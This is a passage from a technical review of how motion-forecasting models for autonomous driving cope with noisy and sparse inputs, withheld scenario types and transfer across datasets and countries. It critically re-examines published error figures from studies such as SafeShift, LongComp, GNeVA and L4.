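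Retraining DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE on histories with radio errors of up to 2 m made both models much more robust, without any change to their design. Their forecast errors then stayed within about 1.2 times the clean level, and within 1.5 times when the radio errors reached 5 m. Smoothing the histories with a Kalman filter, which combines each noisy reading with a simple model of motion, helped much less. With 5 m radio errors, Forecast-MAE had a minFDE of 9.8 m with the filter and 1.8 m after retraining. The original weakness therefore came largely from training on clean data.

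Milder noise can have little effect. Jost and colleagues added small random errors to the input histories of two nuScenes models, and the average change in prediction error was at most about 2 per cent.

Random noise is also easier for a model to handle than an attack, in which software searches for the small change to a vehicle's history that most harms the forecast. Schumann and colleagues found current models vulnerable to attacks and include two kinds in STEP. One shifts a vehicle's recorded positions directly. The other changes control quantities such as acceleration, which then determine the altered path.

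A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, since a better search might have succeeded. *TrajRS* (2026) therefore aims to guarantee that pedestrian forecasts stay within a set distance of the true path, as long as changes to the observed paths stay below a certain size. The guarantee can cover either the best of several predicted paths or all of them. Covering all of them is more demanding, but more useful to a planner that has to account for every predicted path.

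### Fewer, shorter and missing observations

Vehicles receive radio messages from each other one to ten times a second, while models for Argoverse 2 train on ten positions a second. Gadzhiev and Morochko tested whether a model needs retraining for each rate. They trained a small network on full histories, tested it on sparser histories with the gaps filled by straight lines, and compared it with networks trained for each rate. They measured error as the average distance in metres for a single predicted path.

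| Positions per second | Network trained for this rate | Network trained at 10 Hz, gaps filled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.11 | – | – |
| 5 | 3.21 | 3.12 | −2.7% |
| 2 | 3.43 | 3.47 | +1.3% |
| 1 | 3.75 | 4.18 | +11.5% |

Retraining clearly helps at one position a second, but at two the difference is so small that it could be due to chance. The extra error was largest for stationary road users, for whom it more than doubled. Gadzhiev and Morochko suggest that filling the gaps turns small measurement errors into a smooth drift that looks like slow movement.

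How the gaps are filled matters far more than whether the network is retrained. When the 10 Hz network received only two positions a second and the gaps were left unfilled, its error was 34 m. A car driving at 10 m/s moves 5 m between readings half a second apart, but the network treats the readings as a tenth of a second apart, which implies a speed of 50 m/s. Repeating the last known position until the next one arrived also failed, with an error of almost 15 m.

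This network receives no map and no information about other road users, so the results may not hold for the models at the top of the leaderboard. A map could partly make up for missing positions. Schumann and colleagues tested four models that do use maps, and only one performed best with the full ten positions a second, though they ran each setting only once.

Shorter histories also reduce accuracy. When Gadzhiev and Morochko trained their network on only the last five positions at 10 Hz, which span 0.4 seconds, its error was 3.62 m, 16 per cent higher than with the full 5 seconds. In real traffic, a history can be cut short when the tracking software loses a vehicle and then treats it as a new one. *HiMAP* (2026) presents a forecasting model for such cases. The model records which places were occupied at earlier moments and uses this record to reconstruct a vehicle's past, without matching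 earlier detections to individual vehicles.

These noise and sampling experiments use either an intact map or no map, so they don't show what a model predicts when the map is missing a lane or crosswalk, for example after roadworks.

### Whether altered scenes are realistic

A model can fail on an altered scene because the scene could never occur. Navarro and colleagues raise this objection to attacks that simulate hostile drivers, since the simulated movement may be implausible. A higher error would then be weak evidence about the model.

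Bahari and colleagues have evidence that a car could drive their bent roads: they set a speed limit, they found similar roads on real maps, and the rule-based method never left the road. This evidence does not show that drivers would approach the roads as they do in the altered histories. The speed limit is the point at which the tyres lose their grip, and most drivers would slow down well before that. In the scenes where the recorded car had been too fast, the software slowed it only to this limit, and LaneGCN left the road in 85 per cent of them, compared with 66 per cent overall. Some of the failures may therefore come from an approach speed that wrongly suggested a straight road. Shifting points sideways also narrows the road, by 14 per cent in the 31-degree example.

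Deleting road users leaves the remaining tracks unchanged but can make some of them hard to explain. If a cyclist swerves around a parked van and the van is deleted because it didn't affect the recording car, the cyclist appears to swerve for no reason.

In their noise tests, Salehi and colleagues draw new sensor errors for every reading. Real satellite positioning errors tend to drift slowly, so a position that is 2 m off now will probably be about 2 m off a tenth of a second later. If the tests also redraw the 2 m radio errors for every reading, a parked car will seem to jump by several metres ten times a second. That would make models that have not been retrained look worse than they would on the road. It would also make the problem easier to solve by retraining, because a model can average out independent errors but not a steady offset.

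The retraining results are some evidence that altered scenes are useful even if they aren't fully realistic. LaneGCN became better at following bent roads without losing accuracy on recorded ones, and MultiPath++ became more accurate on ordinary scenes after training on scenes with some parked cars removed. But a failure rate on altered scenes can't be converted into a failure rate on the road, because nobody knows how often comparable scenes occur. Researchers can avoid the realism problem by testing on rare situations from recordings, if they can find enough of them.

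## 2023 to 2026: withholding kinds of situation

Scenario-type splits exclude a kind of scene from training, such as roundabouts or near-collisions, and then test models on recordings of it. Higher error on these recordings may come from the unfamiliar kind of situation, but it may also come from new streets or harder scenes.

### Sorting scenarios into types

Excerpts are easiest to sort by road layout. INTERACTION labels its sites as roundabouts, intersections or merging areas, and every excerpt has its site's label. Sorting by manoeuvre requires a rule, for example that a vehicle is turning if its heading changes by more than 45 degrees. To sort by closeness to collision, researchers calculate quantities such as the time to collision, which is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 m behind another and gaining on it at 5 m/s has a time to collision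 of 4 seconds.

Labels that depend on what a driver did next can make a test unfair. Suppose 80 of 100 drivers in a lane go straight and 20 turn left. If a researcher withholds the left turns for testing, the training data for that lane contains only drivers who go straight. The model's error will be high even if it has learned all it could from that data. Labels based only on the observed history avoid this problem.

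STEP, the framework by Schumann and colleagues, can divide a dataset by location or by how safety-critical its scenes are, so researchers no longer need to write their own software for such splits.

### New sites and new layouts

A researcher can separate the effect of a new kind of road layout from the effect of new streets by testing three models on the same roundabout: one trained there, one trained at another roundabout, and one trained at an intersection.

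In *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation*, Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) published results that allow this comparison. They trained a neural network called VectorNet separately on each of six INTERACTION sites (two roundabouts, two intersections and two merging areas) and tested each version on all six. The network receives 1 second of history and predicts the next 3 seconds. A forecast counts as a miss if its endpoint is off by more than 1 m sideways, or by more than a lengthways limit that ranges from 1 to 2 m depending on speed.

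The table averages their miss rates for tests at the two roundabouts and the two intersections.

| Where the model trained | Average miss rate |
|---|---|
| The test site itself | 29% |
| The other site with the same layout | 46% |
| A site with the other layout (roundabout or intersection) | 50% |
| A merging area | 76% |

Moving a model to a new site with the same type of layout as in training raised the miss rate by 18 percentage points. Switching from roundabouts to intersections, or the reverse, added only about 3 more points. Models trained on merging areas did far worse, so the effect of a new layout depends heavily on which layouts the model was trained on.

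These averages cover only four test sites, and the training sets ranged from 10,839 to 127,567 cases. The model trained on the smallest set, from a German roundabout, missed 46 per cent of the test cases from that roundabout. A model trained at an American intersection missed only 40 per cent of them, so the amount of training data evidently mattered more there than whether it was local.

Lu and colleagues also estimated how much each input contributed to forecast accuracy. At one intersection, the map accounted for 4 per cent of the total contribution for a model trained on a merging area and 16 per cent for one trained on a roundabout. On an expressway, a model can forecast well by extrapolating a car's past movement and tracking the cars around it, so training there does little to make it use the map. The tests on bent roads also suggested that models make too little use of the map.

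### GNeVA on withheld roundabouts and intersections

*Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction* withholds whole road layouts from training. It presents GNeVA, a model that first predicts a probability distribution over a vehicle's possible endpoints and then fills in the paths. The map and the traffic determine where the likely endpoints are, but the uncertainty around them depends only on the traffic. This is meant to stop the model from linking its uncertainty to the road shapes in its training data.

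The table gives GNeVA's minFDE in metres for the best of six paths, 3 seconds ahead.

| Tested on | Trained on intersections | Trained on roundabouts | Trained on the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | 1.41 | 1.39 | 0.73 |
| Roundabouts | 1.56 | 1.08 | 0.76 |

The paper compares each model's error on the withheld layout with its error on the layout it was trained on. The intersection model's error is 0.15 m higher on roundabouts, an increase of about 10 per cent, which the paper treats as similar performance. But a model trained on roundabouts has an error of only 1.08 m there, which is 0.48 m lower than the intersection model's, and this difference is the transfer gap. The roundabout model's error rises by 0.31 m on intersections, but there is no transfer gap because it predicts them as well as the intersection model does. Transfer is therefore harder from intersections to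 roundabouts, even though error increases more in the other direction.

The 0.48 m probably reflects both a new layout and new sites. The validation cases come from the released recordings, so the roundabout model probably trained on data from the same roundabouts. The single-layout models may also have had too little data. Training on the full dataset cut the error on intersections from 1.41 m to 0.73 m, even though the added data came only from other layouts.

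The experiment doesn't show how much GNeVA's design helped, because the paper tested no other model on this split. At an unusually small roundabout, quite different from the large ones in the training data, the model predicted only the path to the nearest exit.

### CILF on withheld sites

*CILF* describes a training method that can be added to existing forecasting models. It looks for features that predict movement equally well at every training site. If Lₛ is the model's error at site s, n is the number of sites and λ is a chosen weight, this part of the training minimises

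(1/n) · Σₛ (Lₛ + λ‖∇Lₛ‖²)

The gradient ∇Lₛ measures how much the last stage of the model could still improve by adapting to site s alone. The penalty is zero if the same last stage is optimal for every site. Another part of the method collects features that differ between sites and learns to keep only those that help the forecast.

In the paper's main INTERACTION test, which it calls "cross-scenario", models train on the largest roundabout, merging area and intersection, then predict movement at the other eight sites. Despite the name, only the sites are new. The models have trained on an example of each layout, as in INTERPRET's test on new maps.

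The paper tested three older models with and without CILF. Each model receives 3 seconds of history and predicts a single path for the next 5 seconds. The table averages the final errors in metres, weighting each site equally.

| Model | Known sites | Known sites, with CILF | New sites | New sites, with CILF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-LSTM | 3.56 | 3.40 | 6.65 | 6.39 |
| CS-LSTM | 3.55 | 3.34 | 6.69 | 6.53 |
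| MFP | 3.66 | 3.55 | 6.57 | 6.40 |

CILF lowered errors by 2 to 4 per cent at new sites and by 3 to 6 per cent at known sites. The difference in error between known and new sites therefore stayed at about 3 m for all three models, and it grew slightly for CS-LSTM. CILF seems to have made the models a little more accurate overall without making them transfer better.

### How an average hides a rare type

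Scenario-type splits exist partly because an ordinary test score barely measures how a model handles rare situations. *Beyond Features* (2025), which studies how the choice of data affects forecasting, notes that Argoverse 2 contains only a few roundabouts. Argo AI picked scenarios using an interestingness score that favours difficult cases but doesn't guarantee a minimum number of roundabouts.

Suppose a test set has 25,000 scenarios, including 250 at roundabouts. The errors for these two invented models are minFDE in metres.

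| | 24,750 other scenarios | 250 roundabouts | Average over all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 1.218 |
| Model 2 | 1.18 | 4.50 | 1.213 |

Model 2 ranks higher even though its error at roundabouts is 50 per cent larger, because being 2 cm more accurate in the common cases outweighs being 1.5 m less accurate in the rare ones.

Reporting the error for each type solves this problem. Averaging the types with equal weight also puts Model 1 ahead, at 2.10 m against 2.84 m. But scores for rare types are less precise. If the errors at roundabouts have a standard deviation of 4 m, the average over 250 cases has a standard error of about 0.25 m. With ten cases, the standard error would be about 1.3 m, and the two models would be hard to tell apart.

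### SafeShift and dangerous scenes

Near-collisions are even harder to collect than roundabouts, because careful drivers prevent most of them. *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) therefore searched the Waymo data for scenes that would have been dangerous if somebody hadn't reacted.

Their software starts with measurements for each road user, such as speed, acceleration and how unusual its path is. For each pair of road users, it measures the time to collision, how hard one would have to brake to avoid the other, and how close together in time they reach the point where their paths cross. It converts each measurement so that a larger value means more danger, takes the maximum over the scene, and adds the maxima with fixed weights. A road user's score is then

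S(i) = I(i) + Σⱼ P(i, j)

where I(i) is the score for its own movement and P(i, j) is the score for its interaction with road user j. The scene's score is a weighted sum over all road users, in which those close to a focal agent count for more. The software adjusts it for the number of road users, so that a scene doesn't score highly just because it is crowded.

The software also scores an imaginary version in which a distracted driver continues along the lane at a constant speed. It compares each imaginary path with the recorded paths of other road users, and keeps the higher of the recorded and imaginary scores. For example, a driver travelling at 12 m/s sees a queue 30 m ahead and brakes early. The recording shows an uneventful stop, but the distracted driver would hit the queue after 2.5 seconds.

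Stoler and colleagues held out the top-scoring 20 per cent of about 170,000 scenes for testing. They compared this split with a random one and with one based on clusters of scenes with similar roads and movements. MTR was the leading model on Waymo's benchmark at the time. Each cell in the table gives the validation result, then the test result. The collision rate is the average number of other road users whose recorded paths a predicted path runs into. The recorded paths themselves collide at a low rate, probably because of tracking noise or the way the software detects overlaps.

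| Split | Collision rate, recorded paths | Collision rate, MTR | Final error, MTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.008, 0.009 | 0.062, 0.061 | 1.58 m, 1.59 m |
| Clusters | 0.009, 0.007 | 0.060, 0.051 | 1.50 m, 1.55 m |
| Danger score | 0.005, 0.017 | 0.044, 0.100 | 1.59 m, 1.59 m |

With the danger split, MTR's collision rate more than doubled while its final error stayed the same. A benchmark that measures only distance would not have shown this increase. But the increase doesn't show that MTR transfers badly, because a 1.5 m endpoint error that hits nothing on an empty road counts as a collision beside a cyclist. Even the recorded paths had a collision rate more than three times as high.

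The random split offers a rough check, since its training and test sets have the same sizes. About a fifth of its scenes should be dangerous ones. If the model from the danger split faced the same mixture, its collision rate would be about

0.8 × 0.044 + 0.2 × 0.100 = 0.055

The model trained on the full mixture scored 0.061, which is no better, so leaving out the dangerous scenes doesn't seem to have made MTR worse overall. Training on dangerous scenes might still have helped in those scenes and hurt elsewhere. The calculation also doesn't account for the published figures being averages over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

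To reduce collisions, Stoler and colleagues gave dangerous road users more weight in training, supplied the imaginary driver's score as an extra input, and trained the model to assign its confidence to the path with the fewest collisions. Together, these changes lowered MTR's collision rate on the dangerous scenes from 0.100 to 0.086 but raised its final error from 1.59 m to 1.91 m. The new confidence target alone lowered the collision rate to 0.093, while using only the scores raised it slightly, to 0.103.

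The collision rate on ordinary scenes fell by about the same proportion, from 0.044 to 0.037. MTR's predictions had become more cautious in general, but less accurate. An older model, A-VRNN, improved on both measures, with its collision rate falling from 0.099 to 0.093 and its final error from 5.55 m to 4.94 m.

### LongComp and new combinations

*LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) describes each focal agent by two factors instead of a single danger score, which can't distinguish a driver who brakes hard on an empty road from one who turns calmly through a crowd. The "ego" factor covers the agent's own movement, its lane and nearby features such as stop signs. The "social" factor covers the positions and movements of the road users around it.

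A simplified grid shows what it means to withhold a combination.

| | Nobody near | Car ahead | Cyclist crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | train | train | train |
| Slowing down | train | train | train |
| Starting a left turn | train | train | **test** |

The model trains on left turns and on crossing cyclists, but never on both at once. To predict that a turning driver will wait for the cyclist, it has to combine what it learned from different rows and columns. LongComp calls this a closed-world test. In an open-world test, at least one of the two factors is new to the model. For instance, the researcher might withhold the whole bottom row, so the model never trains on a left turn.

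The real groups don't have such neat names. Stoler and colleagues fed hundreds of measurements from the observed history into neural networks that compressed each factor to 16 numbers, then clustered the results into 11 groups per factor, giving up to 121 combinations. They did this separately for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

To choose which groups to withhold, they measured the error of a Kalman filter, a simple forecasting method, on each group. For the open-world test, they withheld the groups with the highest errors. For the closed-world test, they did the same but then returned half of each withheld group's combinations to the training data.

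The data is split by individual road user, so two road users in the same scene can end up in different sets. A withheld combination may therefore occur on streets that also appear in the training data, whereas INTERACTION's withheld layouts contain new streets.

The table shows the final errors in metres for a small version of MTR, with and without the proposed remedies.

| Test | Model | Familiar combinations | Withheld combinations | Increase |
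|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | MTR | 4.63 | 4.99 | 0.36 |
| Closed-world | MTR with remedies | 4.41 | 4.84 | 0.43 |
| Open-world | MTR | 4.33 | 5.15 | 0.82 |
| Open-world | MTR with remedies | 4.28 | 5.01 | 0.73 |

These errors are far larger than MTR's 1.59 m in SafeShift. The model and data sample differ, but a likely reason for the gap is that LongComp weights each difficulty level equally, so the many easy cases don't dominate the average.

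The remedies add small network modules, which the model mixes in different proportions for different situations, and train the model to estimate how difficult each case is. The paper reports that they reduce the average increase across three error measures from 5.0 to 2.8 per cent in the closed-world test and from 14.7 to 11.5 per cent in the open-world test. However, it calculates both models' increases from the original model's score on familiar combinations. When each model is compared with its own score on those combinations, the improved model has a larger increase in final error than the original in the closed-world test (0.43 m against 0.36 m) but a smaller one in the open-world test (0.73 m against 0.82 m).

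The remedies lowered the final error on the withheld combinations by about 3 per cent in both tests, but this gain could be training noise. When Schumann and colleagues trained models on nine different random divisions of Argoverse 2, the results varied enough to change which of two models looked better.

### Type boundaries and reference models

Results can depend on how researchers define the types of situation they withhold. Stoler and colleagues tried several versions of the SafeShift score. MTR's final error was higher on the withheld scenes (1.64 m against 1.57 m) when they ranked scenes only by what had happened in the recordings, but lower (1.55 m against 1.61 m) when they used only the imaginary drivers. The collision rate at least doubled in both cases, so that result depends less on the definition of danger.

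Two sites labelled "roundabout" may differ in size, traffic and weather, and recordings rarely vary one of these without the others. *CARLA-Round* (Zhou, Yuan and Han, 2026) therefore presents a dataset of simulated roundabouts with controlled conditions. In its tests, traffic density had the strongest effect on prediction difficulty, although simulated drivers may behave differently from real ones. If the withheld roundabouts in a recorded dataset are also the busiest sites, traffic may cause an increase in error that looks like an effect of layout.

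The experiments by Lu and colleagues and the GNeVA paper include reference models trained on the withheld type, which make it possible to distinguish poor transfer from harder cases. For CILF, separate experiments give a rough reference. MFP's final error at the largest intersection was 6.04 m when it trained only on the other intersections and 3.86 m when its training data included that intersection. But the second model had nearly six times as much data, so part of the difference may not be due to the site.

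SafeShift and LongComp lack a reference model for their withheld cases. LongComp partly controls for difficulty by weighting the difficulty levels equally. For a Kalman filter, its closed-world and open-world test sets are both about 20 per cent harder than the familiar data, yet MTR's final error rose more than twice as much in the open-world test as in the closed-world test. Difficulty for a Kalman filter can't explain that difference, though the withheld cases could be harder for a neural network in ways that don't affect the filter.

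Both studies could add a point of comparison by replacing some ordinary training cases with half of the withheld cases, keeping the total number the same, then retraining the models and testing the original and retrained versions on the remaining withheld cases.

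## 2023 to 2026: training on one dataset and testing on another

A roundabout withheld from training still comes from the same dataset as the training data, so the recording equipment, tracking software and map format stay the same. Testing on a different dataset changes all of these, along with the streets and drivers. This is closer to what happens when a company moves its software to a new fleet in a new country, but it makes the cause of a higher error harder to find. Researchers call such a test zero-shot if the model was not trained on the new dataset.

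### WIMP on both Argoverse datasets

Wilson and colleagues trained WIMP separately on each Argoverse dataset and tested each version on both. They used a beta version of Argoverse 2 and scored only vehicles, buses and motorcyclists, because scoring on the first Argoverse covers only vehicles. The errors are in metres for the best of six predicted paths.

| Trained on | Tested on | Prediction time | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
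|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 | 6 s | 1.48 | 2.91 | 43% |
| Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 1 | 3 s | 1.68 | 2.05 | 27% |
| Argoverse 1 | Argoverse 1 | 3 s | 0.75 | 1.14 | 12% |
| Argoverse 1 | Argoverse 2 | 3 s | 0.94 | 1.88 | 26% |
| Argoverse 1 | Argoverse 2 | 6 s | 4.93 | 6.82 | 77% |

When tested on Argoverse 1, the model trained on Argoverse 2 has a minFDE of 2.05 m, compared with 1.14 m for a model trained on Argoverse 1, so the transfer gap is +0.91 m. The Argoverse 2 model's minFDE is still 0.86 m lower than the 2.91 m it gets on its own dataset, because the Argoverse 1 test is much easier. Models predict 3 seconds ahead in Argoverse 1 and 6 seconds ahead in Argoverse 2.

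The average error rises from 1.48 m to 1.68 m, even though the model predicts only half as far ahead. If a forecast starts in the right place and drifts away steadily, its average error is about half its final error, as in the Argoverse 2 home test. On Argoverse 1, the transferred model's average error is 82 per cent of its final error, compared with 66 per cent for the model trained there. Its forecasts must therefore be well off almost from the start. An unexpected turn would not usually produce this pattern, but unfamiliar input might. Argoverse 1 supplies 2 seconds of history instead of 5, with samples that are only approximately 0.1 seconds apart. Some of the 0.91 m may therefore come from the data format rather than the traffic.

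In the other direction, most of the increase in error comes from the longer prediction time. The model trained on Argoverse 1 has a minFDE of 6.82 m on Argoverse 2, compared with 2.91 m for the model trained on Argoverse 2. But it learned to predict 3 seconds ahead, and Argoverse 2 requires 6. When Wilson and colleagues stopped the test at 3 seconds, its error was 1.88 m. Its error on Argoverse 1 is 1.14 m, so 4.94 m of the 5.68 m increase appears only after the third second.

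Wilson and colleagues found that, on Argoverse 2, a model trained on Argoverse 1 had 2.3 times the error of a model trained on Argoverse 2. In the other direction, the ratio was only 1.8. They concluded that Argoverse 2 is the more useful training set, as well as the more challenging and diverse one. That conclusion may not hold at equal prediction times. The paper doesn't report the 3-second error for a model trained and tested on Argoverse 2. If that model's error grows steadily, it would be about 1.46 m after 3 seconds, and the first ratio would fall to 1.3. The Argoverse 1 model would then have transferred better. The two ratios would be equal if the missing error were about 1.05 m.

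The datasets also differ in their cities. Argoverse 2 includes both Argoverse 1 cities and adds Austin, Detroit, Palo Alto and Washington, D.C., so testing includes new cities only when the model is trained on Argoverse 1. The rules for picking focal agents differ too. Argoverse 1 has one map per city, with lane centrelines, while Argoverse 2 has smaller, more detailed maps. Both datasets contain tracking errors, which may differ.

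### Putting datasets into a common format

Other pairs of datasets are even harder to compare. nuScenes has two positions a second, Shifts has five and most others have ten, and prediction times range from 3 to 8 seconds. A network trained at one rate can fail completely at another, as in the 34 m error that Gadzhiev and Morochko reported.

UniTraj, a framework from 2024, combines the Waymo, Argoverse 2 and nuScenes data in one benchmark. *COTTA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in UniTraj's tests still lost substantial accuracy when trained on one dataset and tested on another. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (Westny, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026) notes that both UniTraj and a 2022 study found much better results for models trained on Waymo or Argoverse data and tested on nuScenes than for the reverse.

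Park and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Grimm, Abouelazm and Zöllner on goal-based prediction, in which a model chooses a destination before filling in the path. They report that the brier-minFDE of models trained on Argoverse 2 is 20 to 30 per cent worse on nuScenes, but they don't state the baseline. If the baseline is the same models' scores on Argoverse 2, the figure is a raw drop and includes any difference in difficulty between the two datasets.

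Engineers at Bosch avoided most conversion problems by building a new dataset in the Argoverse 2 format. *Beyond Features* describes the dataset, L4, which has about 90,000 scenarios from Stuttgart in Germany and Sunnyvale in California. Each scenario has the same history, prediction time and map radius as in Argoverse 2, so the leading model QCNet runs on both without changes. The table gives QCNet's minFDE in metres for the best of six paths. The figures average over all scored road users, not just the focal agents, so they are much lower than those on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard.

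| Trained on | Tested on L4 | Tested on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Argoverse 2 | 1.37 | 0.60 |

The transfer gap is 0.68 m for the model trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on L4, and 0.39 m for the reverse. *Beyond Features* takes the higher errors on L4 as a sign that L4's data is harder, but difficulty explains little of the 0.77 m rise in the Argoverse 2 model's error, because the two models' errors on their own datasets differ by only 0.09 m. Even that difference may partly reflect the amount of training data, since L4 has about 72,000 training scenarios and Argoverse 2 has 200,000.

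Much of the gap probably comes from situations that Argoverse 2 rarely covers. Vehicles reach about 150 km/h in L4 but only about 70 km/h in Argoverse 2, and L4 has many more roundabouts. In one roundabout scenario, the model trained on Argoverse 2 struggled to keep its predicted paths on the road, while the model trained on L4 predicted the traffic accurately.

The Bosch and Argo AI datasets share a file format, but their contents differ. Bosch's maps divide lanes into segments differently, and its "bus" category includes trucks. Argo AI searched its recordings for interesting moments, but Bosch did not.

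### The same recording fleet in two countries

Splitting L4 by location removes these remaining differences, because the same project recorded and processed both parts. *Beyond Features* trained QCNet on Stuttgart, on Sunnyvale, and on both together. The errors are again minFDE in metres.

| Trained on | Tested in Stuttgart | Tested in Sunnyvale |
|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Sunnyvale | 1.78 | 0.71 |
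| Both | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The Stuttgart model has no transfer gap in Sunnyvale, where its error is the same as the Sunnyvale model's. But adding Sunnyvale data to the Stuttgart data lowers the error there by 18 per cent, from 0.71 m to 0.58 m, so local data clearly helps, and the lack of a gap does not mean that German training data is as good as American data for predicting American traffic. The transfer gap does not reflect the benefit of local data because the Sunnyvale model, trained on far less data, was a poor reference. The averages for the whole test set imply that only about a sixth of the scored road users are in Sunnyvale, and the training set probably has a similar share.

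The 13 cm improvement in accuracy doesn't seem to come from more data in general. Adding Sunnyvale enlarged the training set by only about a fifth and left the error in Stuttgart unchanged at 0.71 m. *Beyond Features* says the smaller American dataset also improved performance in Stuttgart, but the other measures there improved by at most 2 per cent, which could be training noise.

The Sunnyvale model's error in Stuttgart is 1.78 m, two and a half times the local model's. The gap can't be due to driving culture alone, because the Sunnyvale data is smaller and more concentrated on highways, while the Stuttgart data is more evenly divided between urban and rural roads.

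Drone recordings show a similar pattern. In *DeepUrban*, Selzer and Flohr (2026) present data from one site in San Francisco and three in Germany: a crowded junction in Munich, a parking area in Sindelfingen and a quieter junction near the university in Stuttgart. They tested ScePT, a model that groups nearby road users and predicts each group together. The table gives the final error in metres for vehicles when the model predicts a single path 4 seconds ahead.

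| Trained on | Tested at the German sites | Tested in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Munich | 1.14 | 0.80 |
| All German sites | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| All German sites and San Francisco | 0.98 | 0.60 |

Adding the other two German sites made the model better in Germany but worse in San Francisco. Adding San Francisco data then reduced the error there by 39 per cent without changing the German result. As in the work at Bosch, a small amount of local data helped only where it was recorded.

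The individual figures are uncertain because only about 21 of San Francisco's 211 usable scenarios are in the validation set. One unusual turn could shift the average noticeably, so the increase from 0.80 m to 0.98 m may be due to chance. Scenarios may also overlap by up to 5 seconds, and the paper doesn't mention keeping overlapping scenarios on the same side of the split.

In both experiments, models trained on local data were also tested on familiar streets. All of DeepUrban's San Francisco recordings show the same junction. Bosch kept each continuous recording within one part of the split but did not separate the data by street, and its 274 hours of scenarios cover only 250 km of road. A model trained on Sunnyvale data could make smaller errors because it learned how Californians drive or because it learned the lanes and turns of particular Sunnyvale junctions.

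### Fine-tuning for a new region

A company expanding to another country can fine-tune its old model, which means continuing to train it on data from the new region, so it would rarely have to choose between using that model unchanged and training a new one from scratch.

Park and colleagues compared these options for QCNet in South Korea, using 20,739 scenarios that two cars recorded on fixed routes in Daejeon and Sejong. In one version of fine-tuning, they adjusted the whole network. In another, they froze the encoder, which turns the map and the observed traffic into internal features, and adjusted only the decoder, which turns those features into predicted paths. The errors are in metres and cover only vehicles.

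| Training | minADE | minFDE |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 only | 0.767 | 1.460 |
| Korean data only | 0.540 | 2.720 |
| Argoverse 2, then Korean data, whole network | 0.205 | 0.721 |
| Argoverse 2, then Korean data, decoder only | 0.182 | 0.444 |

The zero-shot model's average error is 0.23 m higher than that of the local model, which was trained only on Korean data, but its final error is 1.26 m lower. Park and colleagues attribute the local model's high final error to a lack of data for learning long-term movement. However, its final error is five times its average error, which means that its predicted paths stay close to the true one for most of the 4 seconds and then swing away near the end. This strange pattern makes the local model a doubtful reference for the paper's headline reductions of 66 and 84 per cent. Fine-tuning still looks very effective without that comparison, because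 adjusting the decoder lowered the zero-shot model's average error by 76 per cent and its final error by 70 per cent.

Park and colleagues attribute the zero-shot errors to Korea's dense traffic, complex junctions and frequent cut-ins. The change of format could also be responsible, because the Korean scenarios provide 2 seconds of history and require a 4-second forecast, whereas the pre-trained QCNet had learned to predict 6 seconds from 5 seconds of history. A simple control would be to fine-tune QCNet on Argoverse 2 scenarios trimmed to the Korean lengths and test it on the Korean scenarios. If most of the error disappeared, Korean driving could not be the main cause.

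The frozen encoder's success fits either explanation. It suggests that the features QCNet learned from American maps and traffic remain useful in Korea, and that adapting the model mostly means changing how it converts them into paths. Because the two cars drove fixed routes, the fine-tuned models had probably also trained on many of the streets where they were tested.

Pre-training helped much less at Bosch. QCNet's minFDE on L4 was 0.70 m with pre-training on Argoverse 2 and 0.69 m without it. L4 has more than three times as many scenarios as the Korean dataset, so it may have been large enough to make the Argoverse 2 data redundant. Fine-tuning on L4 also raised the model's error on Argoverse 2 from 0.60 m to 0.82 m, although this was still better than the 0.99 m of the model trained only on L4. A company that fine-tunes one shared model for each new region would therefore have to retest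 it in the regions it already serves.

A learned model can also fail to match a simple rule even after fine-tuning. For *CAMNet*, Grasselli, Porrello and Grazia (2025) collected radio messages in which cars in Modena, Italy, broadcast their position, speed and heading. They turned a month of messages into 16,051 scenarios in the style of Argoverse 2, but without a map. In 98 per cent of the scenarios there is only one vehicle, because few cars can send such messages yet. Their model, also called CAMNet, passes information between nearby vehicles. The table gives the final error in metres for a single predicted path.

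| Model | Argoverse 2 | Modena, zero-shot | Modena, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 6.03 | 16.13 | – |
| LSTM | 5.22 | 17.71 | 10.29 |
| CAMNet | 7.78 | 36.87 | 31.67 |

Without fine-tuning, every learned model did worse in Modena than a straight-line forecast. The paper says CAMNet beat the straight-line forecast after fine-tuning, but it compares the best of six CAMNet paths (14.56 m error) with a single straight path. With one path each, CAMNet's error is almost twice that of the straight-line forecast. The simpler LSTM did beat the straight-line forecast after fine-tuning.

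The constant-velocity method is not trained, yet its error rose by 10.1 m, partly because fewer vehicles in the Modena data are standing still or crawling. If this rise measures how much harder the Modena data are, difficulty would explain most of the LSTM's 12.5 m increase. But if the fine-tuned LSTM stands in for a model trained in Modena, difficulty accounts for only 5.1 m of that increase and the transfer gap for the other 7.4 m. A constant-velocity forecast can therefore overstate how much harder a new dataset is for a neural network.

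### Predicting transfer from similarity

A team with no labelled data from a new region can't calculate a transfer gap, but it may be able to estimate which existing dataset would be best to train on. Westny and colleagues tested this on 24 datasets, including both Argoverse datasets, INTERACTION, Waymo, several highway datasets and five small pedestrian datasets.

They first trained a neural network on all the datasets together to summarise each road user's movement and surroundings as 32 numbers. The network had to reconstruct the observed movement and predict future movement from these numbers, so the numbers had to capture more than current speed and position. They then treated each dataset as a normal distribution over the 32 numbers and measured how far apart the distributions were.

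Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, depends on direction. For a single number, with mean μ and standard deviation σ in each dataset, the divergence of dataset P from dataset Q is

D(P‖Q) = ln(σ_Q/σ_P) + (σ_P² + (μ_P − μ_Q)²) / (2σ_Q²) − ½

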